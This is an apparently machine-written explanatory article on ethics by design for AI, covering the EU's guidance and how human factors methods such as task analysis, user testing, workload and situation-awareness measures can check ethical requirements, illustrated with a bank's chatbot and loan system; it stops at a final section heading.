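# Ethics by Design for AI: Using Human Factors Methods to Build Trustworthy Systems

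## Ethics by design and human factors: what they are and where they come from

Ethics by design means building ethical requirements into a system throughout its development, as engineers already do for security and reliability. Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, decide and act with technology, and the design of systems to fit them. In developing artificial intelligence (AI), teams can use human factors methods to check whether the requirements set through ethics by design hold once people use the system.

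An app that collects personal information about its users and shares it without asking them violates their privacy however they use it. The harm comes from a decision the developers made before anyone installed the app. Ethics by design generalises from such cases to the premise that design is not morally neutral. This premise holds only up to a point, since many effects of a technology also depend on who uses it and for what. For example, developers can add a consent screen, but an employer can still order staff to press "accept". Good design makes a system more likely to respect a value such as privacy, but does not guarantee that it will.

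### From privacy by design to the EU's guidance

Ethics by design probably grew out of privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into software from the start. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since made a version of that practice a legal duty, called data protection "by design and by default". Ethics by design applies the same reasoning to several values instead of one. Value sensitive design, a separate tradition, does the same for technology in general.

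In 2018 two groups of researchers used the name "ethics by design" for different things. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) meant software that does its own ethical reasoning. Such an "artificial moral agent" would weigh the moral consequences of its options and explain its choice in moral terms. They contrasted this with keeping moral judgement outside the machine, either through a human supervisor or through an environment that makes deviation impossible, such as a smart highway that controls the cars on it. They were wary of the idea, asking in their subtitle whether it is a necessity or a curse, and they insisted that accountability stay with the people who design, deploy or use the machine.

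In *Towards an "Ethics by Design" Methodology for AI Research Projects*, also from 2018, Mathieu d'Aquin and colleagues argued that AI researchers' technical training does not equip them to foresee ethical problems while planning a project. They called for a method that brings in a broader set of skills from the beginning, and used two case studies to work out principles for it. EU policy later used "ethics by design" in roughly this sense, as something developers do, so a system can be the product of ethics by design without any capacity for moral reasoning.

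Politicians adopted the term before anyone had a full method for it. In 2019 the European Parliament demanded that any AI model in use have ethics by design, in a resolution that passed by 572 votes to 54 with 45 abstentions (*Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*). The European Commission had set up an expert group in June 2018, which published ethics guidelines nine months later (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group's seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability (Herrmann, 2024, *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*).

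Two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, then set out to turn such lists into a procedure. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation to the Commission, warned that the EU risked paying for AI that damages human rights, because researchers on EU grants lacked awareness of the ethical issues and had little guidance on them. SHERPA developed training materials and piloted them with researchers in the EU's funding programme, while SIENNA (2021) included a guidance document on ethics by design among its proposals.

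The Commission's guidance of 25 November 2021 built on both projects. In *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, Dainow and Brey (2021) aim to bring ethical principles into the development process so that developers address ethical issues as early as possible and keep following them up. They name six principles: respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. Unlike the expert group's list, this one groups oversight with accountability and has no separate heading for robustness and safety. Dainow and Brey use five steps and six development phases to turn the principles into tasks for engineers.

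The guidance has limited legal force. Many of its requirements contain a capitalised MUST, but applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, need not adopt the approach, and according to a disclaimer, the document is not official EU guidance. Developers are still legally bound by the parts that restate the GDPR. The guidance has also had some influence, and AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) follows its definition of ethics by design.

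### Human factors and the idea of design error

Human factors is several decades older than ethics by design, and it began with accidents. After the Second World War, engineers began to fit machines to people, whereas organisations had previously fitted people to machines, mostly through training. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, treats this change as the origin of today's human-centred approaches to AI.

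The best-known early case is the B-17 bomber, which often crashed on landing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* reports that Chapanis, who in 1942 became the first psychologist at the US Army Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, noticed that the switches for the landing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. A pilot under stress could easily reach for the flaps and raise the wheels instead. Pilots of the C-47 transport, where the two controls were apart and worked differently, did not raise the wheels after landing, which suggests that the problem was the B-17's cockpit and not its pilots. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The confusion then almost disappeared, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes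 Safer* (2022).

Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones, at the same laboratory, looked for the pattern on a larger scale. For the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), they interviewed a hundred pilots and collected written forms from others, asking each for a detailed account of a mistake in reading an instrument or a signal. They sorted 270 accounts into nine types. In 36 of them (13 percent), the pilot had misread the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, and most of these pilots believed they were higher than they were. The dial made this mistake easy because it showed about 40,000 feet, in steps of 20, with three pointers on a face less than three inches across. A pilot had to combine the three positions into one number, sometimes at night and in a hurry.

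These were not beginners' mistakes either, since the person in error was serving as first pilot in 125 of the 270 accounts. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design could eliminate most instrument-reading errors. Their evidence for this is weaker than the study's fame suggests. They assumed at the outset that many "pilot errors" come from the design of instruments, they relied on what pilots remembered and chose to tell, and they did not test new dials against old ones. They did establish that the errors fall into a few recurring types that match features of the instruments. Some of this carries over to other machines. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the questions for drivers and computer users and found that the categories for mistakes with controls transferred better than those for misread instruments.

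The field soon became known as "human engineering," which *Lectures on Men and Machines* (Chapanis, Garner and colleagues, 1947) defined as the application of human factors to engineering design. A textbook followed in 1949. The field's methods also moved into civilian life. At Bell Labs, Chapanis noted that telephone operators made errors in 13 percent of the calls they keyed on pads with two rows of five digits. He tested six other arrangements, and this work helped lead to the keypad now standard on phones.

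Heavy industry learned from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that human errors are often design errors. The President's Commission that investigated the accident called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but it traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, a failure to learn from earlier incidents and deficiencies in the design of the control room. It held the utility, the equipment suppliers and the federal regulator responsible for these problems, and thought they made an accident of this kind eventually inevitable. Consultants whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) quoted in its own analysis judged that nuclear plant procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age". Design causes such errors in the sense that a different design would have made them less likely, though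 operators still make the mistakes.

### The human-centred design cycle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has turned this experience into a standard, ISO 9241-210. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) defines human factors as both a science of how people interact with the other elements of a system and a profession that applies this science to design, to improve human well-being and the performance of the whole system. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it in force.

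The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it. ISO defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. For AI, this includes anyone who uses a system, is subject to its judgements, supplies data to it or is otherwise affected by it. If a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, the applicants are stakeholders even though only the bank's staff use the system.

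Human-centred design consists of four activities. The table shows what each one produces and, as an illustration, what it could mean for the app that collects personal data.

| Activity | Typical outputs | For the data-collecting app |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the context of use | Profiles of user groups, descriptions of current practice | Who uses the app, and whose details sit in those users' address books |
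| Specify the requirements | User needs and the requirements that follow from them | A user can refuse to share contacts and still use the app |
| Produce a design | Scenarios of use, rough and then finished prototypes | A mock-up of the screen that asks for consent |
| Evaluate it against the requirements | Reports of usability tests, field reports, surveys | People try the mock-up, then explain what the app collects |

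If half the people in the last row give the wrong answer, the team goes back to the screen, or further back to the requirement. ISO treats this repetition as unavoidable because nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start, and many needs emerge only when people see a possible solution. A human factors team therefore starts with particular people doing particular work and revises its requirements as it learns. Ethics by design usually starts with principles, as Dainow and Brey do when they work down from six principles to tasks.

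### Trusted and trustworthy

Both fields aim at systems that people can rely on, which makes it easy to confuse a trusted system with a trustworthy one, meaning one that deserves people's trust.

Fitts and Jones recorded cases in which pilots' trust in an instrument did not match its reliability. In 25 of their 270 cases, 9 percent, a pilot accepted the reading of an instrument that had failed or was not working properly. The pilots trusted these instruments, presumably because the readings had been right on earlier flights, and did not know that anything had changed. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel showed that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, and the operators looked for every other explanation first, as KMUW (2013) reported. Pilots also made the opposite mistake. In roughly 5 percent of cases, their bodily sensations conflicted with the instruments and misled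 them about the aircraft's attitude, sometimes so much that they disbelieved a reading.

More trust would have prevented some of these errors and caused others, so increasing trust is a poor design goal. Fitts and Jones asked for research into ways of showing pilots that an instrument is not working. Nearly eighty years later, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society made a similar request in its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America’s AI Leadership*: AI systems should show users, during use, how reliable they are in the current situation. People need to accept an AI system's output when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, but the society doubts that they can do so unaided. Biases in a trained model are often hidden even from its developers, and people tend to start from the machine's recommendation when they form their own view. Warning users to exercise good judgement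 therefore does little to help them catch hidden flaws.

### What "be fair" leaves open

In both fields, it is hard to get from a principle to a product. Suppose a bank tells an engineer that its new lending system must be fair. The engineer could remove applicants' sex from the data, equalise approval rates between men and women, or make sure that the system rejects creditworthy men and women equally often. These are different systems, and the engineer can't tell from the word "fair" which one to build. Dainow and Brey are more specific. They ask developers to avoid bias in the input data, the modelling and the design of the algorithm, and to explain how they will make data about people representative of the target population. That still leaves open how large a difference between groups counts as bias, but guidance for every kind of AI can hardly be more exact.

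Human factors has the opposite weakness. It has turned "easy to use", once just as vague, into something a team can measure. ISO defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users reach specified goals in a specified context. But the definition takes those goals as given, so a system that loan officers find quick and pleasant to use may still discriminate against applicants. Even a clear finding of danger may count for little against a commercial goal. In his memoirs, Chapanis recalled telling the president of Chrysler in the 1960s that a sharply pointed steering column was "a spear aimed at the driver's heart", and getting the reply "Doc, it'll sell".

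Dignum and colleagues recognised in 2018 that ethics by design would require people who can identify which values matter, translate them into technical requirements and then demonstrate that the finished design realises them. For the bank, that means choosing which applicants to compare, at which decision, and the largest gap between them that the system may show and still pass the test.

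## Turning ethical principles into engineering requirements

Researchers and institutions have published dozens of ethical frameworks for AI, but Prem (2023), in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, concluded that many are too abstract to translate easily into the design of a system. The EU's approach is meant to close this gap with a list of tasks. Brey and Dainow (2023), who also wrote the Commission's 2021 guidance, explain the approach in *Ethics by design for artificial intelligence*. They argue that engineers generally lack the skills to recognise and weigh ethical problems, so a team does better when given tasks than when asked to reason about ethics itself. This is plausible, but they do not compare teams given tasks with teams given only principles.

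### From six values to requirements

The approach starts from six values, from which Brey and Dainow derive 26 design requirements. The table gives one example for each value.

| Value | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency | 6 | The system should not create addiction to itself |
| Privacy and data governance | 5 | People can withdraw consent to the use of their data |
| Fairness | 3 | Users with different abilities and beliefs get the same benefits, as far as possible |
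| Well-being | 3 | The system should not harm public debate, for instance by amplifying fake news |
| Transparency | 6 | Users must know that they are interacting with an AI system |
| Accountability and oversight | 3 | Independent third parties can audit the system |

Security is missing because Brey and Dainow think that ordinary development already takes care of it.

Some requirements are much easier to check than others. An auditor can check whether users can withdraw consent, but almost any team can claim to have been "mindful" of environmental sustainability. The wording has also become stricter in places. In the 2021 guidance, Dainow and Brey ruled out AI systems making final decisions on important personal, moral or political issues without human oversight and a possibility of redress. In 2023, Brey and Dainow wrote that AI systems should never make such decisions. A bank whose software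 automatically rejects loan applications, with a supervisor watching and a right of appeal, might meet the 2021 requirement but not the 2023 one.

A team applies the method in five steps. Suppose the bank wants a chatbot that answers loan applicants' questions.

1. Assessment: the team compares the system's objectives with the six values. If the bank wants customers to believe that they are talking to a human adviser, the system is already unethical as planned, and the bank has to reconsider its aim.
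2. Instantiation: the team turns the values into characteristics that this system should have. One of them is that customers recognise the chatbot as a machine.
3. Mapping: the team turns each characteristic into actions. Some add a function, such as a notice, and others rule one out, such as a human name and photograph. Many concern the organisation, for example a formal check of the data for bias before anyone uses it.
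4. Application: the team decides where each action belongs in its own way of working. Earlier versions of the approach include mappings for three common development methods, among them Agile, in which teams build software in short, repeated cycles.
5. Implementation: the team carries out the actions, which is most of the work.

### One requirement through six phases

Implementation has six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, data collection and preparation, detailed design and development, and testing. In the 2021 guidance, Dainow and Brey assign 63 tasks to these phases, 42 of them to the two design phases. A team may repeat or reorder the phases, and not every task applies to every system. The requirement that users know they are dealing with an AI comes up in nearly all of them.

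While setting objectives, the bank's team fills in a checklist. One item is that end-users are aware they are interacting with an AI system, and a team that answers "no" must explain how it will reduce the risk. The chatbot hasn't been built yet, so a "yes" is only a commitment.

At the specification stage, the team turns this commitment into two requirements. The chatbot must have a way to inform users that it is an AI, perhaps through a notification or a form that they accept. Its interface and output must also be distinguishable from a human's as far as possible. A chatbot that says once that it is an AI, then describes what it did over the weekend, would meet the first requirement but still come across as a person.

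In high-level design, the team checks whether each planned feature could mislead people. Dainow and Brey warn that labeling a system a "chatbot" may not be enough, because some people do not know what the word means. They also want people to know when a system is making decisions about them, which would matter if the bank later let the chatbot screen applications.

None of the six tasks for data collection and preparation mentions disclosure. This looks like a gap, because a chatbot trained on transcripts of the bank's human advisers may learn to introduce itself as one of them.

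During detailed design and development, programmers build the notification. The team also has to consider whether the system, including the notification, could mislead people, and it has to make the interface accessible. A notice shown as a small icon, for instance, may never reach a blind customer who uses a screen reader.

In testing, the team checks that the notification works and separately checks that users understand they are interacting with a machine. Dainow and Brey want teams to treat a failure as seriously as a bug and to keep working until the system meets the requirement.

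However, the guidance does not define what counts as a pass. If 85 of 100 customers realise that they are talking to a machine, the bank can't tell from the guidance whether that is enough. Brey and Dainow acknowledge that they specify what a team must do but leave each organisation to work out how, including what a value means for its product. They argue that AI is a general technology, and that a demand for "reliable" software does not specify what engineers should build either. The comparison only partly supports them, because engineers have agreed measures of reliability, such as the average time between failures, while the bank has no comparable measure of whether customers have understood a notice.

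The guidance is also unfinished in places. The published section on privacy still contains what looks like a reviewer's comment proposing recommendations tailored to different types of data, but it offers no such recommendations.

Human factors methods can supply much of what is missing. The table marks where they would help with the chatbot.

| Phase | Tasks | Open question about disclosure | Human factors method |
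|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 2 | Who will use the chatbot, and what do they expect? | Interviews with customers and staff, observation |
| Requirements | 5 | How many users must understand, and how soon? | An acceptance criterion based on user research |
| High-level design | 21 | Which wording do people notice and understand? | Trials of mock-ups |
| Data | 6 | Do the transcripts make the chatbot sound human? | Outside readers judge samples of its replies |
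| Detailed design | 21 | Does the notice work on a phone or a screen reader? | Usability tests with people of different abilities |
| Testing | 8 | After a realistic chat, do users know what they talked to? | A comprehension test |

Dainow and Brey anticipate some of this. They tell teams to consult outside stakeholders at the beginning and to test users' understanding at the end, and they warn that other people may not understand a system's output as its developers do. Yet none of the 42 tasks in the two design phases involves trying a prototype on users. The bank might therefore not discover that customers overlook the notice until the last phase, when, as they acknowledge, it is too late to change many aspects of a system. They expect the final tests to be "mere formalities" if the team has done everything correctly. This seems too optimistic for users' understanding, because developers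 can't know what users have understood until they ask them. In the human-centred design cycle, the team would show customers a rough mock-up of the notice and find the problem while it is still easy to fix.

### The Human Factors and Ethics Canvas

A method from Trinity College Dublin includes this kind of evidence from the start. In *The Specification of a ‘Human Factors and Ethics’ Canvas for Socio-technical Systems*, Cahill (2020) describes a large form that a team fills in together, similar to the one-page canvases companies use to sketch business models. She found that existing ethics canvases made little use of human factors methods. She designed hers to produce an evidence map, which records each question, its answer and the answer's source.

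The canvas has seven stages and a cover sheet that lists the research behind the entries. The team first asks what the problem is, whose problem it is and whether the team has posed the right question. It then sets out what users and other affected people need and how they would benefit. The next four stages are "deep dives" into benefits and harms, personas and scenarios, data ethics, and implementation. A persona is an invented user, based on research, with goals, abilities and habits. A scenario puts that user in a particular situation. For each scenario, the team records what success looks like, what could go wrong and what remains unknown, then lists its design decisions and safeguards. The last stage is a summary that includes the indicators the team will use to judge the system.

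The evidence comes from the literature, interviews, observation, and sessions in which people help design or evaluate the system. For the bank's chatbot, the team would record which customers missed the notice in a trial, why, and what the team changed as a result.

In *Advancing a 'Human Factors & Ethics Canvas' for New Driver Assistance Technologies*, Cahill, Crowley and colleagues applied the canvas to a system that helps older adults keep driving. They sorted older adults into nine profiles, from people in optimal health to people who have never driven, and wrote nine scenarios, including one about a driver who is drowsy from pain medication. They listed 17 ethical issues. Some, such as who has access to health data, would apply to almost any system. Others are specific to this one: whether it is ethical to encourage people to keep driving at all, whether the driver or the system should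 set the level of assistance, and whether the system should give drivers feedback about their health. They also wrote 15 design principles, including that the system should keep drivers engaged and offer alternatives to full automation.

At this stage no older driver had taken part. The researchers relied on the literature, existing data from an Irish study of ageing, and workshops among themselves. They had yet to hold the co-design sessions and simulator trials. The case is therefore good evidence that the canvas helps a team find issues, but it doesn't show that older drivers would name the same ones. It also shows that a team can complete most of the canvas without meeting a stakeholder. Cahill doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The project's web page, Trinity College Dublin's *Human Factors and Ethic's Canvas (HFEC)*, lists publications on assisted driving and on monitoring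 patients, all by Cahill and her co-authors, so people who did not develop the canvas still need to test it.

### Value sensitive design and IEEE 7000

Value sensitive design is older than either method. Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop it in the 1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation:

- In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system affects, directly or indirectly, which values are at stake and what those values mean. For the chatbot, it might conclude that disclosure matters because customers can only decide what to reveal if they know who, or what, is listening.
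- In an empirical investigation, the team studies the people concerned, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. It might find that customers care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about whether a loan officer will read the chat.
- In a technical investigation, the team examines how particular features support or hinder a value. It could compare a notice at the start of the chat with one that stays on the screen.

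Each kind of investigation can change the others. If customers mostly worry about the loan officer, the team has to rethink what it should disclose. Value sensitive design therefore uses evidence about people throughout, whereas the EU approach uses it in a few of its 63 tasks. The disadvantage of value sensitive design is that engineers get no ready-made list, and the team needs someone who can do the conceptual work.

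IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a similar but more formal process. Cahill, writing while it was still in development, expected it to include value sensitive design and stakeholder involvement. A team that follows the standard explores the context where the system will operate, elicits values from stakeholders and ranks them. It then derives ethical requirements from the ranked values, translates these into system requirements, and uses a risk assessment to guide the design. The standard covers systems in general, so the team has to identify problems specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data, on its own. Brey and Dainow consider their approach broadly compatible with the standard and see their focus on AI as the main difference.

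The 63 tasks are probably more useful to a team that has little ethical expertise and is building a familiar kind of product. For an unusual product, it seems better to elicit values from stakeholders first, because the important issues may not be on any list. Trials could test this, but Brey and Dainow compare the methods only in principle.

### Who chooses the values

Brey and Dainow report the criticism that their approach fixes the values in advance. They answer that the six values have broad international consensus behind them and that many correspond to human rights, so the choice was not a matter of personal preference. A team may also add or drop values, but it must work out for itself the requirements and tasks for any value it adds.

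But the consensus they cite is mostly among organisations that write guidelines. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a sample of the US public matched to the census, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data), and AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 people remained, respectively. Each person chose the five most important of 12 values. In the public sample, 76 percent chose safety, and more than 60 percent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When they rated values for specific systems, practitioners also rated them less important on average than the public did.

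Among the practitioners, 52 percent described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26 percent of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27 percent of the gap between the two groups over fairness. They recruited most of the practitioners through an open call on Twitter, so these practitioners may not represent the profession.

In the same survey, respondents in all three groups put privacy before performance when the two conflicted. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across the groups, the choice depended on the use, with respondents favouring fairness for a bank's loan system and performance for a medical system.

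In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia made trade-offs between ethical principles. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education, and each system came with four of 11 principles. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for every principle. Privacy had the highest (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Solidarity was the baseline, at zero, and sustainability (0.02) did not differ significantly from it.

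These weights are small. In the researchers' model, the odds that someone prefers one system to another are *e* raised to the difference between the systems' total weights. People would therefore choose a system that offers privacy over an otherwise identical one that offers solidarity about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The average combines groups with very different priorities. For 13 percent of participants, privacy had a weight of 1.57, meaning they would favor it in about 83 percent of such choices. Another 8 percent cared most about avoiding harm. The largest group, 47 percent, showed only a weak preference, for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to take care of ethics. But some may have answered at random, which would produce similar results and which an attention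 check at the start could miss.

The weights also differed by country. Privacy had a weight of 0.08 in China and 0.37 in Australia, but the researchers used a different recruitment platform in China, which may explain some of the difference.

The surveys partly support Brey and Dainow's reply. Respondents to the 2022 survey generally rated the values as very or extremely important, and even safety, the public's most frequent choice, appears as a requirement under well-being. But both research teams drew their values largely from existing guidelines, so respondents had no chance to name one that the guidelines miss. The bigger problem is that people weigh the values differently depending on their profession, their country and the system in question, and Brey and Dainow give a team little help when two values conflict. For example, the bank may need data about applicants' ethnicity to test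 its loan system for unfairness, data it would otherwise avoid collecting to protect privacy.

A poll can't determine how much weight each value should get either. Carroll and colleagues think developers can appropriately give sustainability and solidarity less priority because users do. But sustainability mostly protects people other than the user, so users' preferences are a poor guide to how much it should count. A survey of this kind also provides little information about why people rank values as they do. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of practitioners who build AI agents, identifies this limit in the 2022 survey. Jakesch and colleagues themselves hold that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but not replace ethical reasoning. They suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a commonly held preference. A team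 using the EU approach could do this with little extra work, since it already records its ethical decisions.

### Reflection and workload

A team busy with a long list of tasks may also think less and overlook a problem that is not on the list. In reply, Brey and Dainow distinguish routine issues from special ones. Routine issues, such as privacy problems with personal data, come up in most projects and need only limited reflection. For special issues, they recommend an ethical impact assessment early in the project, preferably by an ethicist together with the developers. They add that many of the tasks, such as consulting stakeholders, themselves involve deliberation.

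This is a reasonable division of labour, but it is hard to say which issues are routine. Brey and Dainow include possible algorithmic bias. Checking whether the data leave out a group of applicants may well be routine, but deciding whether the bank should equalise approval rates or error rates is not. A team could easily finish the tasks and consider fairness settled. An ethicist might notice the problem, but the guidance only recommends having one "if available". Without one, engineers must recognise special issues themselves, even though the task list was created because they lack ethical training.

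The remaining complaint is that the method is cumbersome, because designers have to read a document of about 30 pages, map its phases onto their own process and carry out dozens of actions. Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022) similarly argued that existing approaches in general seem out of step with how developers build software. Brey and Dainow answer that a team can fit their phases to any development method, and that nobody can deal seriously with ethics by reading one page and talking for a few hours. They calculate that because a project can take several person-years, even half a percent of that time "could still amount to weeks, if not months".

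The calculation is too generous. Five person-years are about 1,100 working days, and half a percent of that is five and a half days, or roughly 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Half a percent would come to a month only if the project took about 18 person-years. The burden is lighter than that of 63 separate tasks, because some do not apply to a given system, others overlap with what data protection law already requires, and a team has to learn the method only once. Even so, half a percent would hardly cover the interviews, prototype trials and comprehension tests that the bank needs for its chatbot's notice alone.

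## Studying users and their work

A user study observes, questions or tests people to design or evaluate a system. A project needs several kinds because the team has to find out first what to build and later whether it works for the people concerned. The table lists the main kinds in the order a project usually needs them.

| Study | What goes in | What comes out | Ethical requirement it can inform |
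|---|---|---|---|
| Observing work | Visits to workplaces, interviews | An account of how people really work | Well-being: what the system might take away |
| Task analysis | Observations, manuals, interviews | Steps, with the information, decisions and likely errors in each | Transparency: what a person must know, and when |
| Dividing tasks | The task analysis, the abilities of people and machine | Who does each step and who can take over | Human agency and oversight |
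| Early prototype tests | A mock-up, a few people, realistic tasks | A list of problems to fix | Transparency and accessibility |
| Final testing | The finished system, a larger sample, criteria set in advance | A pass or a fail, with a margin of error | Any requirement with a measurable criterion |
| Monitoring in use | Logs, ratings, complaints, incident reports | Problems the tests missed, changes over time | Accountability and fairness |

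### From the workplace to the finished system

Suppose the bank wants a system that advises its loan officers whether to approve each application. A researcher first watches officers at work and asks them what they are doing and why, a method called contextual inquiry. According to the bank's manual, officers decide from the form, but in practice they may phone applicants whose payslips look odd. A system that reads only the form would take away these applicants' chance to explain. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) combined contextual inquiry with interviews of scientists and AI developers. Simkute argues that when AI systems are opaque or fit badly into experts' work, the experts either rely on them too much or refuse to use them.

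Task analysis breaks work into steps. For a loan officer, one step might be telling an applicant why the bank refused the loan. The officer can do this only if the system gives a reason the officer can pass on, so the analysis produces a transparency requirement the team might otherwise have missed.

The team then divides the steps between person and machine. Boredom can make an apparently undemanding monitoring task extremely taxing, according to *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006). If the team automates everything the machine can do and leaves the officer only to watch for mistakes, officers may therefore be unable to sustain that oversight.

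Once the team has something to show, even a paper sketch, a few people try it on realistic tasks, often thinking aloud so that the researcher can hear where they go wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people each used one of two commercial AI agents, Operator or Manus, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. Each session lasted an hour and included two tasks and an interview. Paper sketches can hide some problems. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) reports that evaluators found missing features much harder to spot on paper than in a running prototype. On paper, they could therefore overlook the lack of a way to appeal against a refusal.

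In the final test, people new to the system use the finished version, and the team compares the results with criteria it set in advance. The team continues to monitor the system after release. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) used ratings from people doing real programming work with a coding agent, and found that an agent's benchmark performance does not always match users' experience. Researchers can also ask people about failures. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users described a time when an agent did not work as they expected, much as pilots had described misread instruments to Fitts and Jones. Both methods leave out people who gave up on the system and people who never noticed that something had gone wrong.

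### Workload, awareness and trust

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most common questionnaire for workload. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs, choosing the one that matters more to their idea of workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so an officer who chooses mental demand in all five of its pairs gives it a third of the total weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the ratings. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two versions and found that neither was consistently better.

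Workload ratings are useful because two designs may lead to equally accurate decisions while one leaves the officers exhausted. But Hart saw no prospect of a general "redline" above which workload is too high, so a limit of, say, 55 points would be arbitrary. The bank can reasonably require instead that the new system be no more taxing than the current procedure.

Workload scores may be unreliable even for comparing two designs, so it seems unwise to choose between designs on a score alone. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. The paper's own experiment found little evidence that NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire agree with each other or detect the differences that matter to designers of computer interfaces.

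Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. To measure it, researchers can freeze a simulation without warning and question the operator. An officer supervising a queue of automated decisions might have to say how many applications the system has just rejected and which ones are waiting for review. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley tested this technique in two studies and found it was not intrusive.

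Asking people afterwards how aware they were is easier, but they can't report what they failed to notice. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* (Salmon et al.) compared freeze probes with self-ratings and interviews. Only the freeze-probe scores correlated with performance on a planning task, and no two of the measures correlated with each other. Freeze probes also have the most extensive evidence of validity, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews. Their main drawback is that nobody can freeze real work. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested recordings of brain activity, which don't interrupt people.

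Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire or infer it from what people do. For example, they can give loan officers 20 recommendations, four of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones the officers accept and how many right ones they reject. The two measures can disagree for several reasons:

- A questionnaire usually asks about the system in general, while an officer acts on one recommendation at a time.
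- Behaviour also depends on circumstances. An officer who distrusts the system may still accept its advice because there are 40 more applications to get through, and one who trusts it may check everything because the bank punishes mistakes.
- Trust changes with experience, so a rating at the end of a session may not describe the officer's attitude at the moment of decision.

If the requirement is that officers catch errors, the bank should count the errors they catch. The questionnaire can then help explain the count.

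### How many testers?

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users. One randomly chosen tester misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent testers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.31, five testers reveal the problem about 84 percent of the time. With *p* = 0.05, they reveal it only about 23 percent of the time, and the team needs 45 testers for a 90 percent chance of finding it.

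The figure of 0.31 comes from Nielsen and Landauer, who fitted a formula of this kind to 11 evaluations of user interfaces. It is the average chance that one tester or expert evaluator finds a given problem, and it led to the popular advice that five users are enough. But the chance ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the evaluations. It was 0.12 for a set of office programs, and at that rate five testers would find fewer than half of the problems. The 15 people who tested these programs ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person, so more testers would probably have found more problems.

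Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99 percent of the problems, and others found only 55 percent. The worst group of 10 found 80 percent, and the worst group of 20 found 95 percent.

The advice is still sensible for early prototypes, when the team wants to find obvious problems cheaply, fix them and test again. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that the claim covers only problems that affect at least 31 percent of users on the tasks tested.

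Small tests miss harms that fall on few people, which is a serious limitation when testing ethical requirements. Suppose one customer in 50 uses a screen reader, and a chatbot's notice that it is an AI fails for half of them. The problem affects 1 percent of customers, and five random testers have about a 5 percent chance of revealing it. Five testers who all use screen readers have a 97 percent chance. Recruiting from the groups at risk is therefore much cheaper than enlarging a random sample, provided the team knows which groups those are.

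Nielsen (2000) recommended three testers from each group when a product has three or more distinct groups of users, reasoning that the groups' problems overlap. That reasoning fails for a harm that only one group suffers. If the harm affects a fifth of that group, three testers will miss it about half the time. The formula also doesn't account for severity. A confusing menu that annoys a third of customers is easier to find than a fault that makes one customer in 200 lose a home loan.

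### Acceptance criteria and clean results

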